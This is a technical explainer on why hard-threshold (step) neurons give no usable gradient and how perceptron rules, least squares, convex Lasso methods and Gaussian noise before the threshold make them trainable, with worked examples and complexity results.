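# Training hard-threshold neurons: why the step function has no usable gradient and how Gaussian noise supplies one

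## The threshold neuron and its zero gradient, 1943 to 1986

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and passes the sum through an activation function to get its output. Training means adjusting the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The oldest activation function is the step, which outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Networks of these hard-threshold units can compute any logical function. However, the standard training method follows the slope of the network's error, and a step is flat on both sides of its jump, so it provides no slope to follow.

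### From nerve cell to weighted sum

The step function entered neural network research from physiology. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the nerve cell as an all-or-none device. In their model, a neuron fires when at least a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a short time window, and a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. They proved that loop-free networks of these neurons can implement any expression built from "or", "and", "and not" and time delays. The model has no adjustable weights. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn, but for their analysis they replaced the changing network with an equivalent fictitious network whose connections are fixed.

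Adjustable strengths came with the perceptron, a brain model by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A unit in Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, fires if the algebraic sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs is at or above a threshold, and a unit's activity changes the strength of the signals it sends on. In present-day notation, a hard-threshold unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

a = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,  y = H(a).

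Here a is the pre-activation, b is the bias (the negative of the threshold), and H is the Heaviside step function, which equals 1 for a ≥ 0 and 0 for a < 0.

Training needs a measure of failure. A loss is a number that grows with the distance between the output y and the target t; a common choice is L = ½(y − t)². Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes the derivative of L with respect to each weight, that is, the change in L per unit change in that weight, and then moves the weight the other way:

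w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives. A weight affects the loss only through a chain of intermediate quantities, so the chain rule of calculus gives each derivative as a product with one factor per link. For a single hard-threshold unit with one input, the product is

dL/dw = (y − t) · H′(a) · x.

### A unit that cannot improve

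A single unit without a bias computes y = H(wx). With input x = 1 and target 1, its squared-error loss is L = ½(y − 1)². If the weight starts at w = −0.5, the pre-activation is −0.5, the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Raising w to −0.4, or even to −0.001, changes neither the output nor the loss. The loss is 0.5 for every negative w and 0 for every w ≥ 0.

Gradient descent starting at w = −0.5 never reaches a weight that makes the unit correct. The gradient there is the product of three factors, −1, 0 and 1, so it is exactly 0, and every update leaves w unchanged at any learning rate. The gradient is also 0 at w = +0.5, where the unit is already correct, so it is the same whether the unit fails or succeeds.

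In the theory of generalised functions, the derivative of H accounts for the jump. It is the Dirac delta δ(a), which is zero everywhere except at a = 0 and has a total area of 1. In the example, the loss equals ½(1 − H(w)), so its generalised derivative is −½δ(w). Integrating this from w = −0.5 to w = 0.5 gives −½, which is the change in the loss.

However, the delta has a definite meaning only under an integral, and a training program evaluates the derivative at a single point, the current weight. At a weight of −0.5, the delta is 0. A continuously varying weight will almost never land exactly on the jump, and if it did, the derivative would be infinite and useless as a step size. The chain rule above also fails at the jump, because it gives (H(w) − 1)·δ(w), which multiplies the delta by a function that jumps at the same point. This product is 0 if H(0) = 1 and −δ(w) if H(0) = 0, but the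 correct answer is −δ(w)/2. Work from 1992 onwards adds Gaussian noise before the threshold, and averaging over that noise supplies the missing integral.

### One zero factor in a deeper network

In a network with a hidden layer, meaning a layer of units between the inputs and the output, the damage spreads. Let hidden unit j have pre-activation aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and output hⱼ = f(aⱼ). Let the output unit be linear, y = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ. The chain rule then gives

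∂L/∂vⱼ = (y − t) · hⱼ,

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = (y − t) · vⱼ · f′(aⱼ) · xᵢ.

If f is the step function, f′(aⱼ) is 0, so the second product is 0 for any error, outgoing weight and input. The upper weights vⱼ can still be trained, but the lower weights wⱼᵢ stay at their starting values.

The single unit from before shows both effects when it is the hidden unit of a network with outgoing weight v = 0.3 and target 1. If w = 0.5, the hidden unit outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.3. The derivative with respect to v is −0.7, so v grows towards the correct value, while w does not change. If w = −0.5, the hidden unit outputs 0, and the derivative with respect to v is also 0 because it contains the hidden output as a factor. Neither weight changes, even though the network outputs 0 instead of 1.

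With more layers the product grows longer. Write δⱼ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of unit j (not to be confused with the Dirac delta). For a hidden unit,

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) · Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ,

where k runs over the units that unit j feeds. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes these quantities from the output layer downwards. A layer of hard-threshold units sets all of its own δⱼ to zero, and every layer below it inherits the zeros. Only connections that bypass the layer escape.

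### Rules that did without the derivative

Early researchers trained threshold units successfully all the same, because they did not differentiate the step. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, studied an error-correction procedure for a perceptron whose first layer of connections is fixed and whose second layer, leading to a single output unit, can change. If the output is right, nothing happens. If it is wrong, every active connection changes by some amount in the direction of the required answer. With outputs coded as 0 and 1, the usual form of the rule is

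w ← w + η(t − y)x.

This is the chain-rule update without the factor H′(a). In the running example, t − y is 1 at w = −0.5. With η = 0.2, the weight moves to −0.3, then −0.1, then 0.1, where the output becomes correct and the updates stop.

Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the adjustable weights classifies every pattern correctly, and every pattern keeps recurring, then the procedure reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections, from any starting point. The proof uses a quadratic function of the accumulated corrections. Each correction lowers the function by at least a fixed amount, and the function has a lower bound, so the corrections must stop.

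Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, took another way around the step. They trained a threshold unit known as the Adaline, short for adaptive linear neuron, by measuring the error before the threshold instead of after it. The loss becomes ½(t − a)², which is smooth in the weights, and gradient descent on it gives

w ← w + η(t − a)x.

Reed and Marks (1999) describe this in *Neural Smithing* as basically linear regression carried out step by step. The targets are normally +1 and −1, so that the threshold at 0 lies midway between them. At w = −0.5 the error is now 1.5 rather than 1. With η = 0.1 the weight moves to −0.35 and crosses zero on the fourth step. The thresholded output is then correct, but the weight continues towards 1.

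Measuring the error before the threshold can penalize correct outputs. A pre-activation of 3 gives the right output for a target of +1, but it counts as an error of 2, so the rule moves it down. The weights with the smallest squared error before the threshold therefore do not always give the fewest wrong answers after it.

### The hidden unit has no target

Both rules contain t, the unit's target output. The training data supply t for output units but not for hidden units.

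This matters because single-layer networks cannot compute some simple functions. The standard example is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single threshold unit fed directly by the two inputs can compute it, but adding one hidden unit is enough. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) illustrates this with a network of hard thresholds. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of +1 from each input and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, which switches it off when both inputs are on. Such weights are easy to find by hand, but the field lacked a dependable rule for learning them.

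Rosenblatt had explained in 1962 that hidden units are difficult to train because their desired states are unknown. He required that any correction to a hidden unit depend only on local information: its own activity and inputs, its outgoing weights, and the errors of the units it feeds. He then showed that a deterministic rule of this kind can fail even when a solution exists. His example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two output units, in which all the weights start equal. The two hidden units are always in the same state and receive the same corrections, so they stay identical, but the task requires them to differ.

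Rosenblatt's remedy was a probabilistic procedure that he named "back-propagating error correction". If a hidden unit is on and its outgoing weight pushes an output unit in the wrong direction, the procedure marks the hidden unit, with some probability, for switching off. If the hidden unit is off and would help, it is marked for switching on with a second probability. A third, smaller probability applies to units that are off and would not help, so that no unit is permanently lost. The procedure then applies the ordinary perceptron correction to the marked units. Rosenblatt proved that, with bounded weights on the output side, this finds a solution in finite time with probability 1 if one exists.

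Such a guarantee does not cover speed, and the simulations were small. They trained perceptrons with 20 or 50 hidden units to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. With 20 hidden units and 50 connections to each, a network with fixed first-layer weights did worse than one with only 4 connections per unit, and making those weights adjustable improved performance. Learning slowed when the probabilities were large and the threshold low, because the hidden layer kept changing before the output layer could use it. Still, the procedure used two of the factors in the chain rule, the output error and the outgoing weight, but not the derivative of the step.

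### The sigmoid

Rumelhart and colleagues changed the unit instead of the rule. Their generalised delta rule is the recursion for δⱼ given above, and it needs an activation function with a derivative. They ruled out threshold units in so many words, since the derivative of the step is "infinite at the threshold and zero elsewhere". In its place they put the logistic function, an S-shaped curve or sigmoid:

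s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ),  s′(a) = s(a)(1 − s(a)).

This curve was chosen for convenience. Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton noted in *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (1986) that any function with a bounded derivative will do. A bounded derivative makes the calculation possible, but learning also requires a nonzero derivative.

In the running example, the sigmoid unit outputs 0.378 at w = −0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is (0.378 − 1) × 0.378 × 0.622, or about −0.146. This has the correct sign, since a larger weight lowers the loss. With η = 1, the weight passes zero after four gradient descent steps.

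Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), the technical report that preceded the chapter of the same title, describes the results of this approach with hidden layers. The procedure learned exclusive-or in hundreds of runs and got stuck in only two; one solution took 558 passes through the four patterns. Small random starting weights broke the kind of symmetry that had made Rosenblatt's deterministic rules fail. A sigmoid can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues typically trained towards 0.1 and 0.9.

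A sigmoid also has nearly flat regions, but its slope there is not exactly zero. The slope s′(a) peaks at 0.25 when a = 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the output nears 0 or 1, where the unit is called saturated. If the weight in the example starts at −10, the derivative is about −0.000045, and gradient descent with η = 1 needs roughly 22,000 steps to bring the weight up to zero. The derivative still has the right sign, so a larger learning rate reduces the number of steps, unless the pre-activation is so extreme that the computer rounds the slope to zero. For the hard-threshold unit, the derivative is exactly zero whether the weight starts at −10 or −0.5, so no learning rate helps.

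Replacing s(a) with s(ka) makes the sigmoid steeper as k grows, so that it approaches the step. With the weight kept at −0.5, the size of the derivative falls from 0.146 at k = 1 to 0.066 at k = 10, and to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at k = 100. At this weight, a sigmoid steep enough to approximate a hard threshold is therefore almost as hard to train as the threshold itself.

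## Sums of steps can approximate any continuous function but gradient descent cannot place them, 1989 to 1993

Between 1989 and 1993, mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer of hard-threshold units and a linear output unit can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Their theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist but don't show how to find them from data. Ordinary least squares can find the heights of the steps once their positions are fixed. Gradient descent cannot find the positions, because they depend on the weights that feed the hidden units, and the derivative of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

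### Building a staircase

Take a network with one input x and m hidden units. Give hidden unit k an input weight of 1 and a bias of −tₖ, so that it switches on at x = tₖ. If its outgoing weight is cₖ and the output unit has bias c₀, the network computes

f(x) = c₀ + c₁H(x − t₁) + … + cₘH(x − tₘ).

The graph of f is a staircase. Its height is c₀ to the left of the first step, and at each position tₖ it rises by cₖ, or falls if cₖ is negative.

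Suppose g is a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, and the error must stay below ε > 0. Since the interval is closed, g is uniformly continuous, so there is a width δ such that g changes by less than ε between any two points closer together than δ. We divide the interval into m + 1 pieces narrower than δ and put a step at each of the m boundaries between them. We set c₀ to the value of g at the midpoint of the first piece, and each cₖ to the change in g from the midpoint of the piece before the boundary tₖ to the midpoint of the piece after it. These changes add up, so the staircase f has a constant value on each piece, equal to the value of g at that piece's midpoint. Every x in a piece is closer to its midpoint than δ, so f(x) differs from g(x) by less than ε.

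For the target g(x) = x, nine steps at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 give ten pieces. The construction sets c₀ = 0.05 and every other height to 0.1. Across each piece the error runs evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, so the largest error is 0.05 and the mean squared error is 0.1²/12, or 1/1200. With 99 steps the largest error falls to 0.005.

### What the theorems cover

Three papers extended this result to several inputs and other activation functions, but they treat the step differently. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered activation functions that tend to 0 as the input goes to minus infinity and to 1 as it goes to plus infinity. If the activation function is also continuous, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube uniformly, that is, with a small error at every point. For discontinuous activation functions such as the step,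 Cybenko proved only that the average error can be made small, so the error may still be large on a small part of the cube.

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. If sums of hidden units could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a non-zero weighting of the points in the cube, with positive and negative parts, under which the output of every hidden unit averaged to zero. Making a sigmoid's weights very large turns it into a step, so the weighting would also total zero over every part of the cube that a plane can cut off. Only the zero weighting has that property, so no such function exists. The proof does not show how to find the weights or how many hidden units are needed. Cybenko suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

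In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that sums of steps can uniformly approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Their theorem applies to every squashing function, meaning any non-decreasing function that rises from 0 to 1, "continuous or not", and they list the threshold function as an example. The proof approximates a smooth squashing function with a staircase made from copies of a given one, each scaled to height 1/Q and placed where the smooth curve has risen by another 1/Q. Hornik and colleagues choose a smooth curve shaped like part of a cosine wave, which lets them build cosines of w·x + b, and sums of those cosines approximate the target function.

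Hornik and colleagues also showed that n hidden units can fit any n distinct data points exactly. With step units, this can be done by sorting the points along some direction, having one unit switch on before each point, and setting its height to the change in the target since the previous point. Their results do not establish how many units a continuous target requires for a given accuracy. They concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target.

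Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, under mild conditions on its discontinuities, an activation function gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials of degree k fail because their sum also has degree at most k, however many units there are. The theorem covers the step function, which is not a polynomial, but the paper also gives a shorter argument for functions with a jump. Any continuous function of several inputs can be approximated by a sum of functions that each vary along only one direction. Each of these depends on a single number, a·x, so a staircase in a·x can approximate it.

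The units need a bias. Without one, a unit H(wx) with one input can only jump at x = 0, and no sum of such units can approximate g(x) = x. Leshno and colleagues made the same point with the sine function, which yields only odd functions without a bias. They also stated that their paper "does not concern learning". Cybenko wrote that hard thresholds were less common than continuous sigmoids because they lacked good training algorithms.

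*Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (Khalife, Cheng and Basu, 2021) proved that one hidden layer of steps can represent every piecewise constant function of one variable exactly, not just approximately. With two or more inputs, some piecewise constant functions need two hidden layers, but none needs more.

### Heights are easy and positions are not

The staircase has two kinds of adjustable parameter. For one example with input x and target y, the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², and its derivatives are

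with respect to the height cₖ: (f(x) − y) · H(x − tₖ),

with respect to the position tₖ: −(f(x) − y) · cₖ · H′(x − tₖ).

The first derivative contains the step, which is 1 for every example to the right of tₖ. Because f is linear in the heights, the squared error is a bowl-shaped quadratic in them, and least squares finds its minimum in one calculation. The best level on each piece is the average of the targets there. For g(x) = x and evenly distributed inputs, that average is the piece's midpoint, so least squares gives the heights of the nine-step example.

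The derivative with respect to a step's position contains H′, which is zero. This same factor kept the single unit at w = −0.5 in the running example. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the heights of the steps but does not move them.

Because gradient descent cannot move the steps, the approximation error depends on where they start. If nine steps start at random positions between 0 and 1 and least squares sets their heights, the mean squared error for g(x) = x is 1/264 on average, about 4.5 times the error of nine evenly spaced steps.

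A network can also work without adjustable heights. In *A learning rule for very simple universal approximators*, Auer, Burgsteiner and Maass (2008) took the fraction of threshold units that output 1 as the network's output, which gives every unit the same fixed height. Such a network can still approximate any continuous function with values between 0 and 1 by adjusting only the weights that feed the units. Auer and colleagues trained these weights with their parallel delta rule, which performs gradient descent but on a different error measure, and report performance comparable to backpropagation in multilayer sigmoid networks.

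### The training loss in the position of a step

A smaller example shows what the loss looks like as a function of position. Let the network have one step from 0 to 1 at position t, so that f(x) = H(x − t), and let the target again be g(x) = x. The data set has five examples, at x = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The training loss, averaged over the five, takes these values:

| Position of the step | Training loss |
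|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | 0.165 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 0.085 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.7 | 0.045 |
| above 0.7, up to 0.9 | 0.085 |
| above 0.9 | 0.165 |

The training loss is piecewise constant. It can change only when t crosses a data point, because no example's output changes otherwise. Crossing 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged, since outputs of 0 and 1 are equally wrong for a target of 0.5. At t = 0.8, moving the step to the left would lower the loss, but the derivative is 0.

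With n examples, each crossing changes the average loss by at most 1/(2n), so more data makes the jumps smaller and brings the graph of the training loss closer to a smooth curve. The derivative of the loss is still 0 everywhere except at the n data points. Similarly, the nine-step staircase stays within 0.05 of a line with slope 1 but is flat everywhere except at nine points.

That smooth curve is the population loss, the average over the whole distribution of inputs. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, examples to the left of t get output 0 and have error x, while examples to the right get output 1 and have error 1 − x. Integrating half the squared error over both parts gives

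L(t) = ½∫₀ᵗ x² dx + ½∫ₜ¹ (1 − x)² dx = [t³ + (1 − t)³]/6,

L′(t) = t − ½.

This loss has a useful slope at almost every position. At t = 0.8 the slope is 0.3, so gradient descent would move the step to the left. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would move the step from 0.8 to 0.65, then to 0.575, and on towards the minimum at t = ½, where the loss is 1/24.

### Why averaging the derivatives gives zero

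A standard training program averages the derivatives of the loss on individual examples. For smooth losses, this average is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the population loss. For the step, the average is 0 even with unlimited data, although the true slope L′(0.8) is 0.3.

For a fixed example x, the loss is ½(1 − x)² while t is below x and ½x² once t is above it. As t increases, the loss therefore jumps by x − ½ at t = x and is flat everywhere else. At any given t, the derivative is 0 for every example except one with x exactly equal to t, which has probability 0 under a continuous distribution. The average of the derivatives is therefore 0.

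The slope of the population loss is found by averaging the losses before taking the derivative. When t moves by a small distance h, the step passes a fraction h of the examples, and the loss of each changes by about t − ½. The average loss therefore changes by about h(t − ½), and dividing by h gives a slope of t − ½. This slope comes entirely from the few examples that the step passes. As h shrinks, these examples become rarer, but the change in each one's loss does not shrink. Taking the derivative first leaves out this change, because for any fixed example not exactly at t, a small enough move does not carry the step past it, and the derivative of its loss is zero.

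The usual theorem for swapping a derivative and an average requires a bound on how fast individual losses can change. Here, when the step passes an example, the change in its loss divided by h is (x − ½)/h, which grows without bound as h shrinks. Generalised functions give the right answer, because the derivative for one example is (x − ½)δ(t − x), which integrates over x to t − ½. The average over the data can therefore supply the integral that the Dirac delta requires, but only if we integrate before evaluating at a point.

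The same reasoning works for any step in a staircase. Let p(t) be the density of the inputs at the step, and let f₋ and f₊ be the levels to its left and right. Then

L′(t) = ½ p(t) · [(f₋ − g(t))² − (f₊ − g(t))²].

The slope is 0 where the target lies halfway between the two levels, as it does at all nine steps in the first example. A finite data set has no density at t, so a program must estimate p(t) from nearby examples. It could compute the training loss at two step positions and divide the change in loss by the distance between them. Moving the step from 0.8 to 0.85 gives a slope of about 0.325 if many examples lie in between. This method takes extra evaluations for every parameter, whereas backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one pass. Kernel estimates avoid the extra evaluations by averaging over the examples in a narrow window around the threshold.

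### Exact training is NP-complete

Since the training loss takes only finitely many values as the steps move, one could search over the steps' positions. With one input and n data points, a single step has only n + 1 positions that split the data differently. Even for a staircase with m steps, dynamic programming finds the best positions and heights in time proportional to mn² by extending the best fits for shorter stretches of the data.

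The search becomes much harder with many inputs. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag note in *On the Intractability of Loading Neural Networks* that for one threshold unit, linear programming finds weights that classify every example correctly, if such weights exist, in polynomial time. This means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The guarantee no longer holds for a network with two hidden units.

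Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network correct on a given set of examples. A polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

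Their proof translates an NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether a set can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains all of any listed subset. For the set {1, 2, 3} with the listed subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, each element becomes a negative example with only its own input on (100, 010 and 001). Each subset becomes a positive example with its elements' inputs on (110 and 011), and the all-zero input 000 is also positive.

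If the output unit computes "and", both hidden units must accept every positive example, and at least one must reject each negative example. Suppose a hidden unit accepts 000 but rejects both 100 and 010. Turning on either the first or the second input then lowers its pre-activation below zero. Turning on both lowers it further, so the unit also rejects 110, which is a positive example. Therefore no hidden unit can reject all the elements of a listed subset, and the way the two units divide the negative examples solves the splitting problem. Here one unit can reject 010 and the other 100 and 001. Three more inputs and six more examples rule out other functions at the output unit.

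This result covers the worst case for one fixed network. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or input encoding might make a hard training problem easy. In their example, training a network whose output unit computes exclusive-or is also NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming can train that unit.

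Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training one hidden layer of steps is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even with two inputs, if the number of hidden units can grow. This holds even when the question is whether a perfect fit exists. Their main theorem gives the same result for rectified linear units, which output max(0, a) and have a slope of 1 for positive a, yet backpropagation routinely trains large networks of these units. NP-hardness therefore cannot explain why gradient descent fails on steps in particular, which happens because their derivative is zero.

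Froese and Hertrich also derived lower bounds on running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For training one threshold unit to the smallest possible error, or two to zero error, they ruled out running times in which the exponent of n grows more slowly than the number of inputs. Under the hypothesis, solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published the next day, also refutes it, with a proof formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

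The running-time bounds are therefore now unsupported, although nobody has shown them to be false. The NP-completeness and NP-hardness proofs still hold because they do not use the hypothesis. The refutation also does not provide a practical way to train threshold networks. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

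### Listing every position and fitting the heights

Exact algorithms exist for small cases. Khalife and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the global minimum of the training loss for threshold networks with any number of layers. Its running time is polynomial in the number of examples when the architecture and number of inputs are fixed, but the exponent includes the number of inputs times the width of the first hidden layer. With 10 inputs, two hidden units and 1,000 examples, this term alone contributes a factor of 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰.

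*Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search for step positions with a search for step heights. A hidden unit affects the training loss only through its pattern of zeros and ones on the n examples. There are finitely many patterns, so one can list them all in advance and give each its own height. For three examples at −1, 0 and 1, a threshold unit with a bias can produce six of the eight patterns. It cannot produce 010 or 101 because it switches at most once along the line.

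Let D be the matrix whose columns are the possible patterns, y the list of targets and c the list of heights. The problem becomes

minimise ½‖Dc − y‖² + β Σₖ |cₖ|.

This is the Lasso, a standard method in statistics. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The second term penalises large heights and sets most of them to exactly 0, and the patterns with non-zero heights become the hidden units. Ergen and colleagues proved that the solution matches the global minimum of the original network's loss with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) if the hidden layer is wide enough, which takes at most n + 1 units.

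Listing the patterns is the slow part. For n examples, the method takes time of order n³ʳ, where r is the rank of the data matrix, roughly the number of independent input features including the constant one for the bias. With 1,000 examples and one feature plus the bias, there are at most 2,000 patterns. At r = 10 the limit is about 5 × 10²¹. The problem becomes easy again when the hidden units can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. The solution then has a closed form, and with at least n + 2 hidden units, constructing the network takes time proportional to n.

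The convex method's polynomial running time for fixed r is consistent with the NP-hardness result for two inputs, because that result applies when the number of hidden units is limited. The convex method may need as many hidden units as there are data points, and it minimises a loss with a penalty. Froese and Hertrich make the same point about an earlier convex method for rectified linear units.

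For real data, Ergen and colleagues drew the hidden weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, kept only the patterns these weights produced instead of listing them all, and fitted the heights with the Lasso. This gives up the guarantee of a global minimum and leaves the positions to chance. The method still had the highest test accuracy on nine of 13 data sets, compared with four training rules that replace the derivative of the step with a non-zero one. The differences were mostly small. On the image data set CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% accuracy after 9 seconds of training, against 81.0% after 84 seconds for the standard replacement rule. On Spambase, a data set of emails, the replacement rule was slightly better, at 92.4% against 91.9%.

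Different weights can reach the same global minimum of the training loss. Ergen and colleagues note that the optimal loss stays the same if a hidden unit's weights change but their overall size and the set of training examples that activate the unit do not. Such a change may still affect how well the network does on new inputs. In the five-example problem, every position between 0.3 and 0.7 gives the lowest training loss, but only 0.5 minimizes the population loss.

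## Gaussian noise before the threshold, from 1992

Adding noise to the pre-activation of a hard-threshold unit makes its output random, but the average output changes smoothly with the weights. For Gaussian noise, this average is an S-shaped function of the pre-activation with a positive slope everywhere. In *Using random weights to train multilayer networks of hard-limiting units*, Bartlett and Downs (1992) trained multilayer threshold networks this way, with the randomness in the weights. If there is too little noise, the slope is practically zero for units far from the threshold, but too much makes gradient descent optimise a function that differs from the hard network.

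### The average output of a noisy unit

Let ξ be a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The noisy unit outputs H(a + ξ), so it fires when ξ is at least −a. Its output is either 0 or 1, which means that its average equals the probability of firing:

E[H(a + ξ)] = P(ξ ≥ −a) = P(ξ ≤ a) = Φ(a/σ).

Here E stands for the average over the noise. The second equality holds because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric around 0. The third rescales the noise to a standard deviation of 1, since Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most z. The derivative of Φ is the bell-shaped density φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), so by the chain rule

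d/da Φ(a/σ) = φ(a/σ)/σ.

In the running example, x = 1 and w = −0.5, so the pre-activation is −0.5. At σ = 0.5, the unit fires only when the noise exceeds one standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time. Raising w to −0.4 increases the firing probability to 21.2%. The slope of this probability with respect to w at w = −0.5 is φ(−1)/0.5, or 0.484, whereas the slope of the hard unit is 0.

As with the population loss, we have to average first and differentiate afterwards, because the derivative for any single noise value is still zero.

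The average can also be read as the output of a large array of neurons. An, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Bayes-oriented noise injection approach in neural networks*, start from an array of McCulloch-Pitts neurons that receive the same input but independent noise. As the number of neurons grows, the fraction that fires approaches the firing probability of a single neuron, so a large enough array computes the smoothed activation directly.

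### From a spike to a bell curve

If the noise has density p, the average output is an integral over noise values u:

E[H(a + ξ)] = ∫ H(a + u) p(u) du.

Differentiating with respect to a turns H into the Dirac delta, and the integral of δ(a + u)p(u) over u is p(−a). Averaging over the noise supplies the integral that the delta needs, even for a single training example. This averaging is a convolution, which replaces each value of a function with a weighted average of the values around it, using the noise density as the weights. Convolving the spike δ(a) with a Gaussian density gives a bell curve with the same area, 1. A higher noise level σ makes the bell wider and lower, with a peak height of about 0.4/σ.

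The same argument works for staircase functions with many levels. Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini proved in *Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants* that averaging a staircase function over noise is a convolution with the noise density, and that the result has a bounded derivative for all the common noise distributions. Each jump adds one copy of the density to the derivative, scaled by the height of the jump.

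This makes it possible to move the steps that gradient descent could not place. In the earlier problem with five examples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and target g(x) = x, the training loss was flat around a step at t = 0.8. With noise, the step outputs 1 for input x with probability Φ((x − t)/σ). Averaging the squared-error loss over the noise and differentiating with respect to t gives, for one example,

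(x − ½) · φ((x − t)/σ)/σ.

At σ = 0.1, the mean of this expression over the five examples is 0.290, close to the population slope of 0.3. The examples at 0.7 and 0.9 contribute nearly all of it because they lie within one standard deviation of the step. At σ = 0.02, both are five standard deviations away, and the mean drops to 0.000009. The noise density acts as the window in a kernel estimate, and a window much narrower than the gaps between examples usually contains no examples.

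### Other kinds of noise

The convolution argument does not depend on the Gaussian shape. For noise with cumulative distribution function F, the average output is 1 − F(−a), and its slope is the noise density at −a. Each noise distribution therefore produces its own smoothed activation. The table compares four noise distributions, all with standard deviation 0.5.

| Noise | Smoothed activation | Average output at a = −0.5 | Slope at a = −0.5 | Slope at a = −2 |
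|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | error function, ½ + ½ erf(a/(√2σ)) | 0.159 | 0.484 | 0.00027 |
| Logistic | sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a/k)) | 0.140 | 0.437 | 0.0026 |
| Triangular | two joined parabolas | 0.175 | 0.483 | 0 |
| Uniform | hard sigmoid, a straight ramp from 0 to 1 | 0.211 | 0.577 | 0 |

Φ can be written in terms of the error function, erf(z) = (2/√π)∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²) dt, as Φ(z) = ½ + ½ erf(z/√2). In the logistic row, k is the scale of the noise, whose standard deviation is πk/√3.

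The sigmoid that Rumelhart and colleagues used in place of the step in 1986 has steepness k = 1 and equals the average output of a hard-threshold unit with logistic noise of standard deviation 1.81. Making the sigmoid steeper is equivalent to reducing the noise, so a very steep sigmoid has the same vanishing slope as a unit with very little noise.

Some networks, such as the Boltzmann machine, have units that switch on with a probability that rises with their input. *A Simultaneous Perturbation Weak Derivative Estimator for Stochastic Neural Networks* (2019) treats them as threshold networks with random thresholds. If a unit outputs its pre-activation a instead of 1 when it switches on, its average output under Gaussian noise is a·Φ(a/σ). An and colleagues use this to derive the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), an activation function in the same family as the smoothed step.

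The last column of the table shows the slopes for a unit with a pre-activation of −2. Uniform noise with standard deviation 0.5 never exceeds 0.87, so the unit never fires and its slope is exactly zero, as it is without noise. The slope is also zero with triangular noise, which never exceeds 1.22. Gaussian and logistic noise are unbounded, so both give a nonzero slope, and the logistic slope is about ten times as large as the Gaussian one.

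The shape of the noise distribution may matter little in a trained network. Spallanzani and colleagues compared all four distributions on CIFAR-10, using an eight-layer network with three-level weights and activations in all but the last layer. The shape had at best a minor effect on accuracy, while the timing of the noise reduction across layers mattered more. They matched the distributions' widths so that 95% of the Gaussian or logistic noise fell within the range of the bounded noise. Their comparison does not show how a network performs when most of its units start outside that range.

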